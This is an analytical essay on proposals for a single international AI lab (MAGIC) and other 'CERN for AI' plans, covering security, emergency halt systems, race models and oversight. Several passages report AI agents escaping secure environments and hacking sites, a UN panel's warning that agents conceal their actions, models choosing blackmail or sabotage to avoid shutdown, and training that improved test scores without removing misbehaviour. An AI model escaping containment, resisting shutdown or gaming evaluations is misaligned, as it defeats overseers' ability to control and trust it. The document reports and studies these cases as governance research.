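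The programme's founders hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. By May 2026, Ammann judged in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to verification tools, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also changed because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available.

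This outcome is consistent with the MAGIC paper's prediction that safer designs lose out when nobody restrains their competitors, but it does not show that those designs would have succeeded under a cap. Neither approach appears to have produced a general model that matches GPT-4 and has the guarantees the paper calls for, so a lab founded now would still have most of its central task to do.

Developers can add some safety measures to existing designs much more cheaply. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system, introduced in August 2026, that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. A company may be able to pay that and stay competitive.

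### Security at the site

The lab would run on specialised hardware with no connection to the internet, in a building with biometric locks, cameras and patrols. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and accept ongoing "lifestyle monitoring". Hausenloy and colleagues compared this monitoring with the nuclear industry's, which checks workers' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections for early signs of an insider threat.

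MAGIC's contracts would include non-compete clauses barring scientists who left from joining similar AI projects. Within member states, these clauses would add little to the moratorium. They would matter more for projects below the cap and for former staff who moved to a state outside the treaty, though a court there might refuse to enforce them.

The paper also calls for a neutral and secure location. It gives Singapore as an example, citing its technological expertise, stable and technocratic government, and good relations with both the United States and China.

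Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The project hid the atomic bomb from the public during the war, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of its design to the Soviet Union. MAGIC would face a similar danger, since it would deliberately recruit staff from rival states and a thief could copy a finished model onto portable storage.

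A strict air gap would close some routes that software barriers leave open. In OpenAI's July breach, according to 日本時事新聞, the models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components. A physically isolated lab would have no such route, but its staff would have to carry in and inspect every software update and dataset. The MAGIC paper weakens its own air-gap rule by suggesting that researchers need not move to a single site because they can work remotely. Remote access to the models would require an outside connection, which an air gap excludes.

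### The emergency stop

Miotti and Wasil also wanted MAGIC to maintain an emergency "kill switch" that would let world leaders halt AI development and withdraw released models. Regulators would monitor risks and raise an alarm if these exceeded an acceptable level. Officials would then contact the developers or their computing providers and order them to stop a training run or cut off access to a model. To prepare for this, governments would register all training above a compute threshold and keep a direct line to the people running it.

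Governments would rehearse the shutdown procedure every few months. In one suggested drill, officials would imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT had let users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks. They would have OpenAI take the service offline for a few minutes and record how long the shutdown took. The drill would show whether the off switch worked on a company's servers, but no switch could disable open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

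OpenAI has since built a comparable system for its own research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These safeguards follow an incident in September in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and strengthened its network barriers.

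OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the halt system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 reported that in September, monitoring software detected a problem within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A faster halt system would shorten only the part of such a delay that follows the decision, so MAGIC's drills would need to time how long people take to decide as well as how long the system takes to stop the model.

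OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its condition, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company met its own condition in less than two weeks, while its competitors remained free to train. When OpenAI announced an earlier pause in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. MAGIC could wait much longer without losing ground to lawful competitors, and world leaders would share in the decision to resume. It would be weakest in an emergency inside the lab, because it would maintain the alarm for its own failures. Somebody outside its management would need to monitor it independently and have the power to stop it.

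### What the lab could publish

Some safety research would make AI more powerful as well as safer. Hausenloy and colleagues gave the example of a method that reaches the same ability with a smaller opaque model. The lab would use such a method to shrink the part of its system that people could not understand, but an outside developer could apply it to the largest model available and get a much more capable system.

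If a training method cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, publishing it would have the same effect in member states as raising the compute cap tenfold, unless MAGIC immediately lowered the cap by the same factor. A state outside the agreement would ignore the lower cap and use the method in its largest training runs.

The paper proposes vetting research thoroughly before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. But the companies that MAGIC regulated would need affirmative evidence of safety, and Miotti and Wasil expected MAGIC to develop evaluations that could provide it. If the lab kept these evaluations secret, few companies could ever qualify. It could publish them and withhold its training methods, though developers might then train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Whoever voted on releases would have to weigh these risks case by case.

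Secrecy would also slow the research. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a diversity of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution. Dividing the work into compartments would slow it further, because a scientist may not know that a colleague in the next group has already solved part of the same problem. The rest of the world would have to accept a safety argument it could not read, made by an institution with an interest in going ahead.

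Outside examiners with security clearance could reduce that last difficulty. 日本時事新聞 reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations after OpenAI's July breach. Similar teams could check MAGIC's evidence without making its models public. The case for secrecy is strongest for the models and for methods that save compute, and much weaker for evidence that a system is safe.

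As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a coordinated network of fewer than ten labs, each with its own scientific direction. The labs could try several designs at once, and scientists in one lab could check another's proof for mistakes without publishing it. But every additional site would need the same guards, vetting and isolated hardware, and would be another place from which a model or method could escape. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the network would be harder to secure and control, but do not say how much faster the research would have to be to justify this.

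## "CERN for AI" proposals and whether they ban rivals

Andrea Miotti presented MAGIC in TIME as a possible "CERN for AI". CERN is only a partial precedent, because it has no legal monopoly and shares its results openly. Most plans that borrow its name would let companies keep training their own models.

### Why CERN has no equal

Twelve European countries established CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, by treaty in 1954. According to Chatham House, scientists including Niels Bohr had lobbied governments after the war for a joint particle physics laboratory. The member states still fund it with public money. The founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Seifert recounts in *All sounds good except when you look* that Edoardo Amaldi, a CERN founder, wanted science without military involvement.

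CERN has no rival because its machines cost so much. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that once progress in particle physics came to depend on the size of the accelerator, costs exceeded the budgets of research groups, then of universities, then of small countries. Anyone else may build a collider. The United States ran one near Chicago, the Tevatron, until 2011, and began a much larger one in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after its cost soared.

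Belfield thinks the comparison holds on cost, since frontier AI is also becoming expensive. A training run of 10^29 FLOP, which Belfield considers possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Universities and start-ups could not pay for that, but a few of the largest companies might. One company already owns Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Cost may therefore leave a handful of frontier developers rather than one.

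Cost would not keep rivals from training models at MAGIC's moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP. On the earlier assumption that chips achieve 40% of their top speed, such a run takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which comes to $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. MAGIC would therefore need a ban to remain unique, which CERN has never needed because nobody can build a rival to its main collider for that sum.

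Even with ten times any company's compute, a joint project would lead for only a year or two before better algorithms let outsiders catch up. Small particle accelerators have not caught up with large ones in this way.

The analogy is even weaker on secrecy. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens list six attributes behind CERN's success, none of which is a ban on competitors. They write for Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a CERN for AI. Three of the attributes would suit an exclusive lab well enough: a binding treaty, stable long-term funding and concentration at one site. Two others are independence from companies and single governments, and a governing body with both a scientist and a political delegate from each member state. The sixth is the movement of people. Scientists come to CERN for a time, then return to their universities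 and companies with what they have learned. MAGIC's compartments, secrecy agreements and non-compete clauses are meant to prevent this.

Belfield sees another "serious disanalogy" in military use. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor could include rival powers because their work has little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal, and partners could steal the models. He concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. Hausenloy and colleagues see the danger that one state might dominate the others as a reason to put the technology under joint control. CERN's history cannot settle that disagreement, because its members have never had to share anything that could shift the balance of power between them.

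### One name for several institutions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Machinocene's *CERN for AI* quotes a passage he wrote that year about looking "with envy" at colleagues in high-energy physics, who had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. By 2023 the proposal emphasized safety more. In *A CERN for AI*, Marcus promoted it alongside licensing, audits and safety reviews before release. Those rules assume that companies will keep developing AI under supervision.

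The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post that favours an inspectorate, summarises the catalogue in a reply to a reader. Some plans describe a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, others a safety institute that tests models, and others a way to keep European computing competitive. The rest would have countries build frontier models together. The reply adds that the version with a pause is almost absent from mainstream debate because its supporters would have to say the word "pause" out loud. The author drafted the reply with the AI model Claude and gives no count, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the best-known plans fit the description.

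Wright's *CERN to CERN for AI*, a project for a 2023 course on AI governance, had already found it unclear whether some proposals aimed to make AI safer or more capable. Wright also warned that the comparison with CERN could give people false confidence that they knew how to set up such an organisation. Comparing a plan with MAGIC requires knowing whether the institution would train frontier models, what would happen to its rivals, who could join, and who would get the results.

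### Safety research alongside the companies

In July 2023, three months before the MAGIC paper, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which described four international bodies that governments might need. The paper compared only one of them, the AI Safety Project, with CERN. The project would give leading researchers and engineers computing resources and access to advanced models so that they could work together on technical ways to reduce risk. Companies would continue their own research in parallel.

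Of the other three, a commission would build scientific consensus, and a governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run as a public-private partnership, would give more countries access to advanced AI by distributing existing systems or developing new ones. As precedents for the Collaborative, Ho and colleagues cited the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. Governments never created the authority. The proposal is a much closer precedent than CERN for an exclusive laboratory, but Ho and colleagues cited it as an example of an organisation that would hold a dangerous technology, and they did not propose a monopoly for the Collaborative.

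"International Institutions for Advanced AI" identifies two main difficulties with its proposed AI Safety Project: companies might not give it adequate access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most powerful systems. MAGIC's exemption from the moratorium would ease the access problem by letting it train its own models. Losing researchers to a joint project would also matter less under a moratorium, because companies would no longer be training new frontier systems that needed their attention. The ban would therefore help a joint laboratory for reasons unrelated to winning a race. But a government could also address the access problem more simply, by requiring companies to open their models to approved researchers.

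An open letter of October 2023 calling for an international AI safety treaty came closer to MAGIC. Its signatories wanted worldwide limits on training compute and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improved. They also wanted a "CERN for AI Safety" to pool expertise and serve as a platform for developing safe AI, and they wanted other countries to have access to safe models through controlled interfaces. The letter did not exempt the laboratory from the compute limits. If the limits applied to it, its staff could study only models that everyone else was also allowed to build.

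The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), launched by Switzerland, is also called a "CERN for AI" but is very different from MAGIC. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a decentralised network in which partners around the world pool computing power, data and talent for projects of public value. It has no single laboratory from which anyone could exclude competitors.

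### Joint projects to build frontier models

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, worked on a scheme much closer to MAGIC. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) lists a recommended $15,000 grant for it and describes two institutions that would reinforce each other. An International AI Agency would monitor and verify how countries used their chips. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, and chip import restrictions would enforce this. A CERN for AI would bring frontier training runs together in one facility and share the resulting models under the agency's supervision.

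This arrangement has a central lab and a means of restraining everyone else, but the grant summary specifies no compute limit for outsiders. Instead, it makes safe practice the condition for buying chips. If the agency decided that a country could train frontier models safely, that country would apparently keep its chips, and the central lab would have a lawful rival. The lab's exclusivity would therefore depend on how the agency defined "safe".

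Belfield's longer paper narrows the membership to the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. It takes the F-35 fighter programme as a better model than CERN, because that project has one dominant government and several tiers of partners, though Belfield notes that it became notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would grow in five stages:

1. Governments agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buy the next generation of chips, since other buyers will already have ordered the current one.
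2. The partnership builds a cluster and carries out one frontier training run, with risk assessments and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members buy a newer generation of chips and train a larger model.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. Chipmakers could sell their best chips preferentially to the partnership, or eventually to nobody else, for a specified period.
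5. The partnership negotiates monitoring and verification with adversaries.

A monopoly would thus come late, if at all, and through the supply of chips rather than a limit on training. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments could supervise them more easily than every data centre. But competitors could keep training with the chips they already had. They would have far more than a run of 10^24 FLOP needs, so exclusive sales of the newest chips would not help enforce a limit as low as MAGIC's. China, outside the partnership, could also keep making its own chips.

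Belfield expected the partnership to have a clear lead, which its members would use to take more time over safety. This resembles the MAGIC paper's argument about racing, but MAGIC is meant to end the race, whereas Belfield's partnership is meant to be so far ahead that its members needn't worry about it. The lead would have to last despite improvements in algorithms and any extra effort China made in response to being excluded. Belfield compared the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties, relying on judgement rather than measurement, and ranked it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility.

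Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote the Ho paper, proposed a broader merger. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a single civilian effort that would pool the resources of many countries and companies, possibly at several sites, to develop AI safely, securely and "in the global interest". Each company that joined would mean one fewer rival, but the agreement would bind only those who signed it, and the developers least concerned about safety would have the least reason to sign. Brundage was not sure that this was the right overall plan.

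In October 2025, researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which discusses how to design such a laboratory.

### Europe's version

In Brussels, a CERN for AI usually means a way for Europe to catch up. The best-developed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, published under the organisation's earlier name, International Center for Future Generations, proposes spending €30 billion to €35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing infrastructure. The think tank's op-ed *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* puts this at about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme.

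According to *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web summary of the plan, the laboratory would have one central hub for researchers and one to five hubs for computing. It would be open to EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area, and to Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Its staff would mainly pursue trustworthy AI, through several competing lines of research. Reddel and Pataki wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that it could also earn revenue and train large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text.

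Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* models how its lab would work mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency, rather than on CERN. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had suggested ARPA as a model for European innovation policy. ARPA is known for giving programme managers wide freedom to fund risky projects and drop those that fail. Legally, the lab would be a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU creates with partners, often from industry, and not a new treaty organisation like CERN.

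This design would not slow the companies that the lab was trying to catch. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a computing cluster for the generation of models after GPT-5 would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, so the whole European budget might buy one. If the members divided the money equally among five computing hubs, each would get at most €7 billion, before any spending on staff. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that, without a pause, a new European laboratory would remain two or three generations behind.

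The lab might still be worth having, because researchers can study many safety problems on models somewhat behind the frontier, and European governments may want a supplier they control. But if trustworthy designs were less capable than ordinary ones, customers could buy the ordinary ones elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues added a moratorium because of this "safety tax". In a 2026 comment on Silicon Continent, one co-author of a CERN for AI plan wrote that they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading laboratories.

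The European Commission has used the name for a different kind of project. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, she launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. This includes a new €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, large computing centres intended for open, collaborative development of the most complex models (EUbusiness, 2025). The Commission called the arrangement a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". It has also offered research grants under the heading AI for Science, mostly through Horizon Europe.

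Hoos and Irgens say none of this is a CERN. The gigafactories are supercomputers spread across the continent rather than one laboratory, and AI for Science is largely a bundle of funding calls due over a few years. They also require independence from industry, which a partnership with companies lacks. By that standard, the Centre for Future Generations' lab, which would mix public and private money, would not fully qualify either.

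Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations reacted more mildly, calling the sum very promising but asking where the facilities would be and how they would be run, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). The think tank has since tried to steer RAISE, the Commission's scheme for AI in science, towards its own design. In *The RAISE trilemma*, it recommends an independent institution with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes across Europe.

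The gigafactories would also conflict with a moratorium. They are meant to help European developers train very large models, but MAGIC's rules would let only the sanctioned lab use them for that. A government that supported both kinds of "CERN for AI" would be funding computers that most customers could not use for their intended purpose under its own treaty.

### How the plans compare

| Plan | Would it train frontier models? | What happens to rivals? | Who may join? | Who gets the results? |
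|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, in stages | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Any country that signs the treaty | Members, after vetting |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | No, it would study existing models | They continue | Leading researchers and engineers | Safety work for wide use |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Possibly | They continue | Governments and companies in partnership | Countries that lack access |
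| "CERN for AI Safety" in the 2023 treaty letter | Within the compute limits, unless exempt | The same limits apply to them | Countries in the treaty | Others, through controlled access |
| Inspectorate and lab (Future of Life Institute grant) | Yes, in one facility | Chip imports depend on safe practices | Countries that accept verification | Shared under the inspectorate's supervision |
| US-led partnership (Belfield) | Yes | Folded in later, with possible exclusive chip sales | US allies and Western companies | Partners, with the US first |
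| Civilian joint effort (Brundage) | Yes | Invited to pool resources | Many countries and companies | Intended for the global interest |
| European lab (Centre for Future Generations) | Yes | They continue | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Partly commercial |
| Gigafactories (European Commission) | They would help others do so | They continue | European public and private partners | Open development, by the Commission's account |
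| ICAIN | No, it pools resources for projects | They continue | Partners worldwide | Network partners and public projects |

Of these ten plans, only MAGIC combines a worldwide ban on large training runs with an explicit exemption for its own lab. The treaty letter also limits training runs worldwide but states no exemption. Belfield's two plans could come close to a monopoly by controlling chips, although neither sets a threshold for a moratorium. The remaining six do not restrict outside developers.

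The comparison with CERN may partly explain this. CERN's supporters remember that governments created it by contributing money and scientists, without taking anything away from anyone. Politicians can promise the same for AI without confronting the companies that would lose under a ban. The comparison therefore helps win support for a shared laboratory but not for the moratorium, which is harder to negotiate.

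### Demis Hassabis and the pause

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has gradually moved closer to combining a joint international lab with oversight of other projects. In an October 2023 interview with the Guardian, he said he wanted an international "Cern for AI safety" to do research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. By early 2025 he was speaking of a CERN for AGI, in which countries would develop frontier AI together, with an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects.

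At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other major AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," Hassabis replied. He added that it had always been a dream that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

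The question assumed the most difficult condition, that all the competitors had already accepted a pause. Hassabis agreed to support a pause on that condition, but he was not proposing that governments impose one. A voluntary pause would also end if one company changed its mind, and it would not bind a newcomer.

The version Hassabis described also differs from MAGIC in timing. MAGIC would stop companies at once, whereas Hassabis would have them compete until AGI was near and then finish the work together. They would have to agree that AGI was near just when each had the most to gain by continuing alone. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* would gladly support a pause in which DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI merged their work, but does not expect one because it considers the heads of those companies too egotistical to accept a merger.

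## Whether one lab would be safer than several

The main argument for a single lab is that it could delay without being overtaken by a lawful rival. It would have less reason to skip known precautions and would have time to look for new ones. The best-known mathematical analysis of AI races covers only the use of known precautions.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams do not mind who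 wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team does win, which comes to ε/n because each team wins one race in n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

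s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety (s = 1). The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the level of safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5. A team that dropped every precaution could close the whole gap in capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest at μ = 1, but only a fifth of it at μ = 5.

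| What each team knows | Disaster risk at μ = 1: two teams | Five teams | Disaster risk at μ = 5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than recklessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Risk is lowest in every column when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the three authors.

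The paper gives no result for a single team, and its formulas assume a rival. (With n = 1, the formula above would imply that a lone team cuts corners whenever μ is smaller than e, even though it has nobody to beat.) But the reasoning behind the formulas extends to one team. The only reward for cutting safety is a better chance of beating someone else, so a team with no rivals would choose s = 1 and never cause a disaster.

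That result depends on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. If the best known precautions still left a 30% chance of disaster, a lone team would run that risk even if it took all of them. The model also leaves out the passage of time, so it cannot show the benefit of waiting for better methods. And if governments came to suspect that someone was training in secret, they would have a reason to hurry the treaty lab, even though it was the only one permitted.

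### Five projects or one

In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But if several labs go on to build dangerous systems, each one could cause a disaster. If five independent projects each have a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project.

Replacing several labs with one reduces the risk less if the labs would fail for the same reason. Let q be the chance of a flaw common to every lab, such as a training method that gives models unintended goals, and let p be each lab's chance of failing independently. The chance that at least one of five labs fails is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^5. If each lab's total risk is 5% and half of it comes from the common flaw, five labs have about a 14% chance of disaster. That chance falls to about 9% if four-fifths of each lab's risk comes from the common flaw, and to 5%,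 the same as for one lab, if all of it does.

Events in 2026 suggest that much of the risk is common to several labs. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, a United Nations panel of 40 experts warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But a joint lab that hired from these companies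 and started from their models would inherit the same methods.

The illustration also bases risk on the number of projects, but it should use the number of attempts to scale up. A single lab that doubled its training compute six times, with a 5% chance of disaster each time, would run a total risk of about 26%, slightly more than five labs that each doubled theirs once. One lab is safer than several only if it makes fewer doublings in total or makes each one safer, so its advantage depends almost entirely on its rule for when to stop.

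### MIRI's case against a joint lab

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts the ban but rejects the exemption for one lab. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, published on the book's website, agrees that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else, since otherwise it would run out of time. But it argues that nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely and that joint management would not provide it, just as alchemists who pooled their efforts still could not turn lead into gold. In the terms of the race model, MIRI denies that any lab can currently achieve s = 1.

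MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, so it does not consider safe superintelligence unreachable in the way that the alchemists' goal was unreachable through chemistry. It disagrees with MAGIC about who should look for the missing knowledge and by what means. MIRI would invest in making adult humans more intelligent, which also has no established method, but it does not ask others to accept this as a condition of supporting a halt.

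MIRI's other objection is that a director may come to think the job is to approve research, or may not want to disappoint optimistic scientists who promise a cure for cancer if the rules are relaxed a little. The director would have to refuse thousands of proposals, probably for decades. If reviewers have a 99.9% chance of rejecting each dangerous proposal and their mistakes are independent, they have a 63% chance of approving at least one out of 1,000. A cap without exceptions avoids most of these decisions. MAGIC's reviewers would face more pressure, because member states would have joined partly for the medical advances that it hoped to deliver first.

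*If Anyone Builds It* supports this objection with two disasters from 1986, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It argues that in each case people had already called off the test or launch three times and found a fourth cancellation too embarrassing. MIRI admits it knows less about institutions than about AI. The count of three is poorly supported.

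The website's own notes list three attempts at the Chernobyl test, in 1982, 1984 and 1985, rather than three cancellations. They also mention that the final test started late and that operators expected to lose their jobs if they failed to run it. Fear of dismissal is a more serious motive than embarrassment, and an institution can do more about it. The operators also did not know that their reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly increase its power under certain conditions, although Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983. A lab that kept its scientists in separate compartments could leave them unaware of known dangers in the same way.

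Before Challenger's last flight, NASA postponed the launch three times and scrubbed it once. MIRI leaves out one postponement because it came a month earlier and arose from delays to another shuttle mission, Columbia's. NASA had put off the Columbia launch more than three times before it went ahead safely, so people are capable of delaying a launch more than three times. The events of the night before Challenger's launch are better evidence for MIRI. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. NASA's official procedures put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to proceed, as MAGIC's would, but that evening the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

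Both examples are failures, and a fair test would also include people who kept refusing. From 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval of thalidomide for more than a year while its American distributor repeatedly pressed her. Reports then arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects. But Kelsey's agency did not make drugs, and MIRI's objection is strongest against an institution that both builds AI and decides whether building it is safe.

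Governments could separate those jobs. Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, with states setting up a new organisation at the start to specify when AI development could safely go ahead. Officials who did not also run a laboratory would find it easier to refuse permission, though they would still face pressure from governments that wanted the cures.

### The threshold dilemma

A commenter in the online discussion of Miotti's 2023 treaty draft thought that exempting MAGIC from the cap would be a very bad idea. They argued that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own, but if it is high enough to leave doubt, exceeding it is unsafe for MAGIC too.

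A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is now clearly low, since companies have trained dozens of larger models and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the cap is meant to prevent. Governments would reasonably ask why only one lab should be allowed to do what those companies have already done. They would more readily accept a cap near the present frontier, but the first model above it might be dangerous no matter who trained it.

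MAGIC's supporters can reply that no one knows how much training compute is dangerous, so a cautious cap leaves a margin above it for careful research. Suppose officials think the danger threshold is somewhere between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, with equal odds for each factor of ten. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP then has a 25% chance of being over the threshold. Under MAGIC's stop-and-wait rule, the lab would not train it until staff could show that the step was safe. If staff can locate the threshold before they reach it, the lab can use the margin. If they cannot, the risk is 25% whoever trains the model, and it would still be 25% if five labs trained similar models of that size, because all five would be on the same side of the threshold.

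The commenter also made the political argument that people can accept that something is too dangerous for anyone to build, but not that it is dangerous and a more responsible group should therefore build it. Smallpox is a partial counterexample. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus under an arrangement with the World Health Organization, and other countries have tolerated this for decades, though they have argued about whether to destroy the stocks. But those laboratories hold a virus that doctors can already vaccinate against, while MAGIC would be making something new.

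The stop-and-wait rule makes the exemption less dangerous by keeping the lab from using it for long periods. The exemption is worth having only if some necessary safety research cannot be done on smaller or existing models.

### Alignment research in 2026

Much useful research does not need a new frontier model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each attempt, an agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. If the chip ran at 40% of its top speed, each attempt used about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, excluding the small model's original training. That is less than a thousandth of the treaty draft's danger threshold. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

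However, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an advanced commercial model, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A powerful model was therefore useful for doing the research, even though the model being studied was small. Under a freeze that left existing models in use, scientists outside the lab could still work this way. If governments withdrew those models, perhaps only the lab could. All ten faults also have public benchmarks, and Chen and his co-authors distinguish them from harder tasks, such as supervising work that people cannot judge or finding information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers.

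Older models can also yield general lessons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why AI models from several companies had sometimes chosen blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's most capable models. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like the test dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

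The researchers also trained a model on very different examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This matched their best earlier result with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Earlier training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

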